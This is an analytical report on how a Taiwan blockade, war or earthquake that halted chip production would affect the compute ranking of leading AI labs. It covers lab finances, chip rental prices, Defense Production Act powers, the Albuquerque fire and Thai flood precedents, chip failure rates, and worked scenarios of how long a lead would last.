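A blockade or war long enough to change the labs' ranking would probably also cause a deep recession. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to keep paying rent on their chips while customers cut spending and investors became more cautious. A lab that missed its payments could lose chips it was already using to a rival with more cash. The American government could also redirect computing power by ordering cloud companies to serve some customers first.

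### How large the economic shock would be

Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year, more than the 2007–09 financial crisis or the Covid-19 pandemic. A year-long blockade would cost a little over half as much.

| | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| World GDP | −9.6% | −5.3% |
| American GDP | −6.6% | −3.2% |
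| Chinese GDP | −11% | −8.9% |
| Taiwanese GDP | −40% | −12.5% |
| Assumed fall in output of advanced electronics | 75% outside China | 60% |
| Assumed fall in output of other products that use chips | 65% outside China | 30% |
| Assumed trade between the US and China | None | 50% tariffs |

The model assumes that factories cut output in proportion to the shortage of chips, because a car can't be finished if it lacks even one cheap chip. Stockpiles could reduce the losses. If every industry that uses chips stopped completely, a war would cost more than 15% of world GDP.

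Bloomberg assumes both scenarios last a year so that it can compare them with others. It thinks a war of a few months is plausible and a blockade would end well before a year, so its totals may be too high. But its estimate of the financial damage may be too low. Bloomberg models the market shock from a war on the one that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and warns that a Taiwan crisis could do more damage because share prices now depend heavily on AI.

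Older estimates vary widely. Jacobs, in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*, cites a 2022 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association that estimated American output would fall 11% if Taiwan's chips stopped coming. *What A Taiwan Invasion Would Cost China* cites a Rhodium study, also from 2022, that conservatively estimated damage of at least $2 trillion to $3 trillion. These figures are for a blockade, a war or a complete loss of Taiwan's chips. An earthquake would probably cost much less, since trade with China would continue and most of TSMC's plants would recover sooner.

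### Which labs depend on outside money

A halt would reduce how much money the labs needed, because there would be no new chips to buy. To keep its place in the ranking, a lab would mainly have to keep paying for the chips it already used. Some labs could do that much more easily than others.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic relies on lenders for some of its largest projects. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which investors committed $34.5 billion to a company that buys Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The chips will draw more than 1 GW. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. If a halt stopped deliveries, they would keep most of the undrawn money. Anthropic would get fewer TPUs but should not have to pay for the missing ones.

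If Anthropic stopped paying for the TPUs it had, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. Broadcom would have a strong reason to seek a good price, because it has promised to cover up to $29 billion of the lenders' losses. Google would be an obvious buyer, since it already runs TPUs in its own data centres.

Google could also end up with some of the buildings. Lenders have provided another $15.2 billion for five data centres that Fluidstack, a cloud company, will lease for Anthropic's use. At one of them, Lake Mariner in New York State, Google can take over the lease if Fluidstack stops paying rent. So if Anthropic defaulted and Fluidstack could not pay the rent without Anthropic's payments, Google, DeepMind's parent company, might gain both chips and a place to run them. Epoch AI uses a figure of 977 H100e per megawatt for Nvidia chips and TPUs. At that rate,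 1 GW would power about 1 million H100e, a fifth of what Anthropic might have at the end of 2026.

Such a default looks unlikely in the first year of a halt. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Its compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. If it was still paying SpaceX the original $1.25 billion a month during that quarter, the full rent of $3.1 billion a month will raise its quarterly bill to about $15.6 billion. If Anthropic received all the money from the share sale, it could pay that bill for about 15 months without any revenue, not counting salaries and other costs.

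Anthropic would also have some revenue. According to Epoch AI, it was earning at a rate of more than $47 billion a year by May. If revenue fell to half that rate, the share sale could cover the gap in the compute bill for about two years.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI would be more exposed. It expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's annual revenue rate passed $25 billion in February. Revenue would have to average twice that rate over the year to cover the compute bill alone. OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public, so if a halt began now, the company might have to raise money while share prices were falling.

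Microsoft, as a large shareholder in OpenAI, would have a reason to help it. Microsoft could let OpenAI delay payments or lend it money in exchange for more shares. OpenAI might then keep its chips but lose some control over how it used them.

#### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Google and Meta have less spare cash than they used to. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on operations and investment than they take in. The $3 trillion in the title also includes commitments by Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

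However, these companies are short of cash because they are building so much. A halt would stop much of their spending on chips, although they would still owe money for buildings, energy and leases of up to 30 years. Their other businesses would pay for the chips their labs already use. DeepMind is probably the safest of the five leading labs, because Google earns money from both advertising and cloud customers. Meta depends more on advertising, which usually falls in a recession.

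Anthropic provided about a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic stopped paying, SpaceX would lose that income but could take back more than 1 million H100e of computing power. A credit crisis could therefore hurt SpaceX financially while giving its subsidiary SpaceXAI more computing power.

### Scarcity would make existing chips more valuable

In most recessions, the price of industrial equipment falls because companies have more of it than they need. In a halt, the price of AI chips might rise instead, since nobody could make replacements. The rise in chip rental prices during 2026 gives some idea of how this might happen.

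SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported early in the year that the rental price of an H100 had risen 40%. By June, SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* put it at $2.82 an hour, roughly twice Epoch AI's figure for August 2025, though the two sources measure prices differently.

The price of renting a newer chip, Nvidia's B200, rose even faster on one marketplace, from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). SemiAnalysis listed a B200 price of $3.68 for April, so most customers were probably paying less than the marketplace price.

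Owners of old chips gained as well. TrendForce relays a report from China that an H200 system bought for 2.45 million yuan in February 2025 had risen in value to 3 million yuan over a year later. American export controls make chips unusually scarce in China, so the Chinese market is a better guide to the effects of a halt than the American one.

Renters with fixed prices could also benefit. Suppose a lab had rented 100,000 B200s for a year at the early-March price of $2.31 an hour each. At a market price of $4.95, it would save $2.64 per chip-hour, or about $2.3 billion over the year. The lab would have a strong incentive to keep paying its rent, and other companies might lend it money to do so. But its landlord would be just as eager to get the chips back, and would probably be less forgiving of a missed payment.

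The 2026 price rise came from growing demand, and a recession could reverse some of that growth. SemiAnalysis lists new funding for AI companies as one cause of the shortage, along with the popularity of Anthropic's models and of open models. If investors stopped funding AI start-ups, many would have to give up their chips, and labs with cash could take them. A credit squeeze could therefore move chips from small developers to large ones even while rents stayed high.

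Rents would probably rise during a long halt if customers kept paying for AI. OpenAI would be in the most danger in the first few months, when share prices could fall quickly and higher prices for its products might not yet have made up for lost investment.

### What American law allows

#### Priority orders and allocation

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 gives the president broad powers over private companies for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two powers in Title I. The president can require companies to fill government orders before others, which agencies do regularly, including for software and IT services. The president can also require companies to accept contracts and can allocate goods and services among users. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War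 but has barely used the allocation power since.

Title I very likely covers cloud computing. The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* refers to "materials, services, and facilities", and a data centre full of rented chips fits that description well. Under the normal rules, a company can refuse a priority order for a service it does not already provide. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle rent out AI chips, so they could not refuse on that ground. Meta might be able to, because it uses nearly all of its chips itself. If it did, the government would have to rely on its less tested power to allocate Meta's chips.

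A priority order could also benefit a private lab. If the Pentagon gave its contract with a lab a priority rating, the lab would normally pass the rating on to its suppliers for that work. Its cloud provider would then have to serve that contract before other labs' unrated work. But the rating would cover only the defence work, so the lab could not use it to get chips for an unrelated training run.

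The DPA does not let the government take ownership of a lab's chips. The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

#### Limits on these powers

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president can use Title I only if the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and the government cannot get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. AI chips would probably meet both conditions in a long halt.

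A bill in Congress would also limit the use of Title I to national, natural-disaster and public-health emergencies. A war over Taiwan would easily justify declaring a national emergency, but an earthquake there would be a less obvious case, even if it caused the same chip shortage.

Most of the Act is also about to expire. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved its end date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. This extension was part of a stopgap funding bill that became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Congress has usually renewed the Act, but Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* reports that the government lost most of these powers on 30 September 2025. The government did not get them back until November. If a halt began during a similar gap, cloud companies could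 ignore new priority orders until Congress acted, which it would probably do quickly.

#### Loans for a struggling lab

Title III of the Act allows the government to make or guarantee loans for production and services essential to national defence. A president who considered OpenAI essential could try to use this power to keep it in business. The Act's fund is small for such a rescue, because it can carry over only $750 million of uncommitted money a year, about 2% of the debt financing Anthropic's TPUs. Congress could provide more, as it did in 2021 with $10 billion for the pandemic.

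#### Export bans

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence for sending AI chips abroad, including many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. During a halt, the department could use the law to keep chips made in Arizona in the United States, but not to make one American company hand chips to another.

Export controls cover only part of cloud computing. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres covers some chips that Chinese companies rent, but it does not restrict which American customers a cloud company serves. An export ban would mostly help American labs as a group. A lab that had planned to install new chips overseas would benefit less, because it would have to find space for them at home.

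### What officials have planned

American officials have often warned about a cutoff. In January 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that a blockade of Taiwan or the destruction of its chip plants would be an "economic apocalypse", according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*. Jacobs reports that national security officials have also privately briefed executives from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm.

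The US government's main response has been to move production. Jacobs describes a goal of shifting about 40% of Taiwan's chip manufacturing to the United States, backed by threats of 100% tariffs on companies that don't buy half their chips from American plants. The government has also agreed to take a 10% stake in Intel. These policies could increase the number of chips available in a later halt, but don't determine who would get them.

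The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 comes closest to a plan for dividing up compute. According to Defense One (2025), it calls for the government to "codify priority access to computing resources" for the Pentagon in a national emergency. The Pentagon could probably already demand some priority under the Defense Production Act, but a standing agreement would be faster and leave less room for dispute.

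Recent uses of the Act suggest that the administration would first try to increase supply. When fuel prices rose in October 2026, it planned to use DPA money to increase refining, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. It did not ration fuel, but it has prepared for stronger measures in energy. An order in March gave the Energy Department power to use Title I, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump’s DPA Play*. Money would help less in a chip shortage, since new plants take years to build.

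### Three policies and the labs they would favour

#### Leave the market alone

If the government did nothing, chips would gradually move to whoever could pay the most for them. Google could protect DeepMind's supply, and Anthropic could use the money from its share sale to outbid smaller companies. OpenAI could do the same if it found investors. Start-ups and universities would probably lose the most.

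The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) supports a version of this approach. It proposes a financial market for compute, with spot prices and contracts for future delivery, so that smaller users would not need long contracts with hyperscalers. During a halt, such a market would make spare chips easier to find, but also easier for a rich lab to buy.

#### Reserve compute for defence

The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. At the prices in Anthropic's TPU and data-centre deals, that would buy about 1 GW, or 1 million H100e. If a halt came before the Pentagon could build its own data centres, it might try to get a similar amount of compute from cloud companies.

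One million H100e would be less than 3% of the 37 million that may be in the United States at the end of 2026. If every user gave up the same proportion, the labs' ranking would not change. But if the whole amount came from OpenAI's share, OpenAI would fall from a projected 5.2 million H100e to 4.2 million, behind Anthropic's 4.8 million. The choice of cloud provider could therefore affect the ranking more than the total amount taken. A war might require far more than 1 million H100e.

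Meta would probably lose the least, since the Pentagon's main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. SpaceX may join them. LiFO's *SpaceX* cites a Wall Street Journal report from July 2026 that the company was discussing a deal worth billions of dollars to supply the Pentagon with compute. If SpaceX had to serve the Pentagon first, Anthropic could lose some of the chips it rents from SpaceX.

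Labs on good terms with the Pentagon might also do better. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic because it would not let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein notes that other leading labs had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had also accepted them for classified work. The Pentagon would probably use reserved chips to run models from labs that accepted its terms. Those labs would gain revenue and influence, though not necessarily more compute for their own research.

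#### Pool the labs' compute

The government could also combine the labs' chips in one national project, an assumption in the forum model of a Taiwan invasion. At the end of 2025, a pool of the five leading labs would have had 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone and about ten times as much as SpaceXAI. Smaller labs would gain access to far more compute than they could get on their own, and OpenAI would give up its lead.

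The labs could agree to this voluntarily. One section of the DPA allows the government to arrange agreements among competitors and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. That section has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In June 2026 President Trump issued a finding that appears to use it for munitions and supply chains, not AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*.

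Forcing the labs to join would be much harder. The president might claim that the power to allocate "facilities" covers data centres, but Rozenshtein argues that the government's legal position weakens as its demands go beyond priority access to existing products. A lab could comply under protest and ask a court to block the order within days. The AI Action Plan does not propose such a merger.

If a pool did form, which lab led it would matter more than how many chips each lab had contributed. A lab that chose which models the pool trained could direct several times its own compute, even if it had ranked fourth or fifth before the halt. The other labs might still own or rent their chips but would have little say over what ran on them.

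## How long a fixed order would last

No halt has yet occurred to show how long AI labs would stay in the same order, but two accidents since 2000 have disrupted the supply of parts that rival electronics companies shared. The ranking of companies changed in both industries. Ericsson lost ground in mobile phones and had not recovered it four years later, while Western Digital lost first place in disk drives and regained it within six months.

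### The Albuquerque fire

In March 2000 a small fire broke out at a Philips chip plant in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Nokia and Ericsson together bought 40% of the plant's chips, and both were about to launch phones that needed them, according to a business-school case study by Walker and Wilson. Staff put the fire out before the fire brigade arrived. Managers promised to restore output within days, but smoke and soot damage kept production down for months.

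According to Ericsson's *The problem with mobile phones*, Nokia immediately began redesigning its circuit board to use fewer Philips parts, and its managers went to Philips' head office to demand extra resources. At Ericsson, the technician who took the call did not tell his supervisors until early April. Nokia lost no production, but Ericsson ended up about 7 million phones short.

The annual market shares below are from Gartner (2001, 2002, 2005). The quarterly shares are from Gregson's *Nokia leads in phone sales* (2000) and The Register (2001).

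| Period | Nokia | Ericsson | Nokia ÷ Ericsson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 26.9% | 10.5% | 2.6 |
| First quarter of 2000 (the fire) | Almost 28% | 11.5% | 2.4 |
| Third quarter of 2000 | 30.6% | 9.7% | 3.2 |
| Third quarter of 2001 | 33.4% | 8.0% | 4.2 |
| 2001 | 35.0% | 6.7% | 5.2 |
| 2004 | 30.7% | 6.2% (as Sony Ericsson) | 5.0 |

Ericsson fell from third-largest phone maker before the fire to fifth in 2001 and sixth in 2004. The fire can explain only the first part of that decline. If Ericsson had sold the missing 7 million phones in 2000, its share for the year would have been about 11.5%, the same as in the first quarter. But most of the fall came in 2001, when its sales dropped 35% in a market that shrank by 3%. Ericsson itself gave other reasons. Its board wanted phones with longer battery life, built-in aerials and better designs, and the company was moving production out of expensive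 plants in Sweden and the United States.

In a halt, a lab could not switch manufacturers as Nokia did, since moving a large AI chip to another manufacturer would probably take two years or more. Nokia's competition with Ericsson for what Philips could still deliver is more relevant. Both companies depended on the same Philips plant, and Nokia, which pressed Philips first, lost nothing.

### The Thai floods

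In October 2011, floodwater rose to 1.8 metres at Western Digital's main disk-drive factory in Thailand and stayed for more than a month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Lessons of Thailand’s Flood*. Seagate's Thai plant was on dry ground, but its shipments still fell by 8%, probably because the floods also caused a shortage of components.

The 2011 figures come from Semiconductor Digest, and the 2012 figures come from Tom's Hardware, including its article *Western Digital Regains HDD Market Lead in Q2*.

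| Quarter | Western Digital (million drives) | Seagate (million drives) | Western Digital ÷ Seagate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third of 2011 | 57.8 (33% of the market) | 50.8 (29%) | 1.14 |
| Fourth of 2011 | 28.5 (23%) | 46.9 (38%) | 0.61 |
| First of 2012 | 44 | 61 | 0.72 |
| Second of 2012 | 71.0 (45%) | 65.9 (42%) | 1.08 |

Western Digital recovered quickly partly because Thai navy divers helped it salvage its tools. It also bought a rival, Hitachi GST, whose drives are included in the 71 million in the last row. Seagate bought Samsung's drive business at about the same time. If the acquired businesses are counted with their buyers, Western Digital shipped 1.42 times as many drives as Seagate before the flood. By mid-2012 it was first again, but with a smaller lead.

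The mergers changed the industry for longer than the flood did. They raised the top two companies' combined share from 62% to 85%, according to eWeek's *HDD Market Recovering After Devastating Thai Floods*. Supply Chain HQ (2012) reported a forecast that total shipments would pass their pre-flood level a year after the flood, but that prices would stay high.

Both precedents exaggerate how fast labs could change places, because market share counts only what a company sells in a given period, while a lab's compute includes everything it has accumulated. Suppose one lab had 1.14 times as much compute as another, the ratio of Western Digital's sales to Seagate's before the flood, and that compute normally grows 2.6-fold a year. Suppose the labs' supply of new chips then changed as disk-drive sales did in the quarter disrupted by the flood, with the total falling 30% and the two shares moving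 from 33% and 29% to 23% and 38%. The first lab would still have 1.03 times as much compute as the second, whereas Western Digital's sales fell to 0.61 times Seagate's.

A halt in Taiwan would also hit the labs more evenly than the flood hit the drive makers. Seagate kept its factory, but no American lab has a comparable source of AI chips.

### How fast chips fail

Without new chips, the order could still change if one lab's chips failed faster than another's. Most failure statistics count interrupted jobs, though, and a chip that interrupts a job often works again after a restart.

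The longest record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) counts 4,220 first failures of two serious kinds among 19,319 of Titan's Nvidia processors, or 22% in nearly seven years. That is about 3.5% a year if every processor served the whole period, and more if some did not. Both kinds pointed to failing resistors on the circuit boards and often led operators to replace the processor, according to *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023).

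Newer chips seem to fail more often, but the evidence covers much shorter periods. Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s for 54 days and recorded 220 disruptions caused by the processors or their memory. Tom's Hardware converts this to a failure rate of about 9% a year. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 processors would have a failure every half-hour, which works out to about 17.5% a year. Both figures include faults that a reset would fix, so the share of chips lost for good is probably much lower.

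In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) counted more than 63,000 errors over two and a half years in the logs of Delta, a research system at the University of Illinois, but a few faulty processors caused more than half of them. Only six of the 848 processors in the main analysis (0.7%) had a memory error that the hardware could not correct, and the operators probably replaced those six. The average machine was available 99.5% of the time.

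One failed processor can stop a training job that uses thousands, so even short interruptions matter. Cui and colleagues estimate that large jobs would need 5% to 20% more machines than they use at any one time.

#### Spare parts

During a halt, a hardware failure that is minor today could become permanent if no replacement part were available. IBM has reported hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, and many of the failures required vendor repairs, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). If no machines were repaired, a fleet failing at 2% a month would lose 22% of its machines in a year. That is an extreme case, since operators could repair some servers with parts from other broken ones.

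Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *DumpsterCluster*. They built a cluster of 128 Nvidia V100s, a chip from 2018, entirely from second-hand parts and ran it for a year. They first tested the chips under load, rejected the weak ones, and kept 10% more processors than they needed.

A reserve of that size would last almost three years if 3.5% of a lab's chips failed permanently each year, and just over a year if 9% did. Labs would also need spare server parts, such as circuit boards, some of which come from Taiwan.

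#### Old fleets and new ones

Labs that have grown fast have younger chips. If a lab's compute triples every year, the average age of that compute is 1 ÷ ln 3, or 0.91 years. If it quadruples, the average is 0.72 years. Based on recent growth in spending, the average ages of OpenAI's and Anthropic's fleets would differ by only about two months, although Anthropic also rents some older chips at Colossus 1.

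Few chips at any lab are old yet. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months, according to Epoch AI, so only about 8% of it can come from chips more than three years old. Age would start to matter if a halt lasted several years, by which time nearly every chip would be older than most are now.

AI chips may last longer under heavy use than the three-year maximum that is often claimed. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces that claim to an anonymous Google employee quoted by an anonymous investor, and gives several reasons to doubt it. Google says it has eight-year-old TPUs in full use, and in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100s, the Nvidia generation before the H100. On the Titan supercomputer, more than 95% of the best-cooled processors were working after three years. Cooling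 made a large difference there, so labs with chips of the same age could lose them at different rates.

### Why old chips leave frontier training

Labs usually stop training their largest models on a chip long before it breaks. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, defining a frontier model as one of the ten largest by training compute when it came out. For the five designs since the V100 that labs had stopped using for frontier models, the median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Epoch excluded any chip used for a frontier model in the previous seven months, because labs might use it for another.

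Despite this figure, a lab's compute could still be useful four years into a halt. Labs abandon old chips because new ones do more work for the same money and electricity. Nvidia's B200 performs about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, according to Epoch AI, so a data centre that is short of power gains a lot by replacing A100s. In a halt, there would be no new chips to replace them with. Power would probably be less scarce too, since some data centres would have been built for chips that never arrived.

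The H100 came out in 2022, so it has now reached the median age at which labs stop using chips for frontier training. But if a halt began today, labs would probably keep training on it for years.

### The queue after production restarts

The order would stay fixed for some time after the halt ended. If TSMC's plants had to start from blank wafers, labs would receive no extra compute for about five to ten months after the plants restarted, while chips went through production, server assembly and installation. Any half-finished wafers that survived would shorten the wait, and finished chips trapped in Taiwan could leave as soon as the ports opened.

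Production might also take a long time to return to its old level. In *The Development of Supply Chain Risk Management Over Time* (Norrman and Wieland, 2020), an Ericsson manager says a wafer plant takes 15 minutes to close and two years to bring back to full production. The manager was describing the 2008 financial crisis, when chipmakers cut capacity and some suppliers went bankrupt. TSMC has recovered from earthquakes in about a week, but its suppliers were healthy then and its customers were still buying. A blockade followed by a recession could be more like 2008.

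TSMC would divide the first chips among chip designers, the designers would divide theirs among cloud companies, and the cloud companies would divide theirs among labs. TSMC would probably start from existing bookings. Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* cites a DigiTimes report that Nvidia had reserved more than half of TSMC's CoWoS packaging for 2026, followed by Broadcom and AMD. If TSMC honoured bookings in those proportions, labs that use Nvidia chips would get most of the early supply, and Google and Anthropic would depend more on Broadcom's share.

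Designers that had paid in advance would have a stronger claim, because TSMC would otherwise owe them money. But a booking is only useful to a company that can still pay the balance. A lab that ran short of cash during the halt might have to give up its place to a richer rival.

Orders placed before the halt would matter less the longer it lasted. After a three-month halt, TSMC could resume the old schedule. After five years, most customers would want different chips, and some would have moved to Samsung or Intel. TSMC would have to negotiate new contracts, so the labs' finances at that point would matter more than their old orders.

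### Three worked cases

Suppose Lab A has 6 million H100e on the day of the halt and Lab B has 4 million. In a normal year, Lab A receives 5 million H100e of new chips and Lab B receives 7 million, so without a halt B would catch up with A after about a year. The cases below assume that normal deliveries stay constant, although in practice they have been growing, and that neither lab takes existing chips from anyone else.

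| Assumption | 3-month halt | 18-month halt | 5-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog | 3 months of normal deliveries | 3 months | 3 months |
| Surviving supply after the backlog | None | 5% of normal deliveries | 10% of normal deliveries |
| Chips lost for good | 3.5% a year | 3.5% a year | 3.5% a year |
| New chips start running | Month 6 | Month 24 | Month 66 |
| Deliveries after that | Normal | Normal | Half of normal |
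| Split of all new chips, A to B | 5 to 7 | 5 to 7 | 5 to 7 |

With wear included, a lab that starts with compute C and receives N a year has, after t years:

compute = C × (1 − w)^t + N × [1 − (1 − w)^t] ÷ −ln(1 − w)

Here w is the fraction of chips lost each year. After the three-month backlog, A has 7.19 million H100e and B has 5.71 million. In the 18-month case, surviving supply then adds 0.25 million a year for A and 0.35 million for B over the next 21 months. By then A has 7.18 million and B has 5.96 million, a ratio of 1.21.

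| Halt | A ÷ B at the start | After the backlog | When new chips start running | One year later | B passes A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.50 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 0.96 | Month 15 |
| 18 months | 1.50 | 1.26 | 1.21 | 0.94 | Month 31 |
| 5 years | 1.50 | 1.26 | 1.03 | 0.94 | Month 69 |

In all three cases, A keeps its lead throughout the halt and for another 9 to 13 months. But the lead shrinks, and almost half of it is lost in the first three months, while the labs install the backlog.

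The next table changes one assumption at a time, always in A's favour, and gives the ratio a year after new chips start running.

| Change | 3-month halt | 18-month halt | 5-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| There is no backlog | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| A gets all the surviving supply | No change | 1.03 | 1.72 |
| B's chips fail at 9% a year | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.16 |
| A and B swap shares after the restart | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.12 |

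#### Three months

In a short halt, how new chips are divided after the restart matters most, because about half of the compute the two labs have between them a year later arrives after production resumes. If TSMC and the cloud companies kept to their old schedules, the halt would delay B by only about three months. OpenAI and Anthropic are closer in compute than these two labs. If their compute grew as fast as their spending, a three-month halt starting at the end of 2026 would mean Anthropic catches up at the end of July 2027 instead of the end of April.

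#### Eighteen months

The restart split again has the largest effect on who is ahead a year after chips return. During the halt, who gets the surviving supply matters more. If A received all of it, A's lead when production returned would be 45% instead of 21%, and if B did, the lead would be 6%.

The new chips could also be better, since designers could keep working during the halt. Computing power per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year, which would double it in 18 months. If TSMC could make the improved designs straight away, and delivered as many chips as before, B would pass A in less than four months instead of seven. B would probably take longer than that, because some of the improvement normally comes from new manufacturing processes, which TSMC would have had little chance to develop.

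An 18-month halt could leave OpenAI and Anthropic nearly tied for a very long time. With a three-month backlog and no surviving supply, OpenAI would be about 2% ahead from spring 2027 until the end of 2028. The uncertainty in both labs' figures is many times larger than that gap.

#### Five years

Even a tenth of normal supply would add up to 6.3 million H100e over the five years between the end of the backlog and the restart, more than B would have when the backlog ran out. If B received all of it, B would take the lead about a year and a half into the halt. If no supply survived, A would still be 26% ahead when production returned, five and a half years after the halt began.

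Wear could also change the order in this case, but only if one lab's chips wore out faster than the other's. If both lost 9% of their chips a year, A would have 6.4 million H100e at the restart instead of 8.4 million, and the ratio would be 1.01 instead of 1.03. If only B's chips failed that fast, because they were older or had worse cooling, A would be 32% ahead.

The assumption that existing chips stay where they are is least plausible over five years. Rental contracts typically run for about that long, so most of those in force at the start would expire before the end. If A outbid B for a quarter of B's chips just before production returned, A's lead would rise from 3% to 71%.
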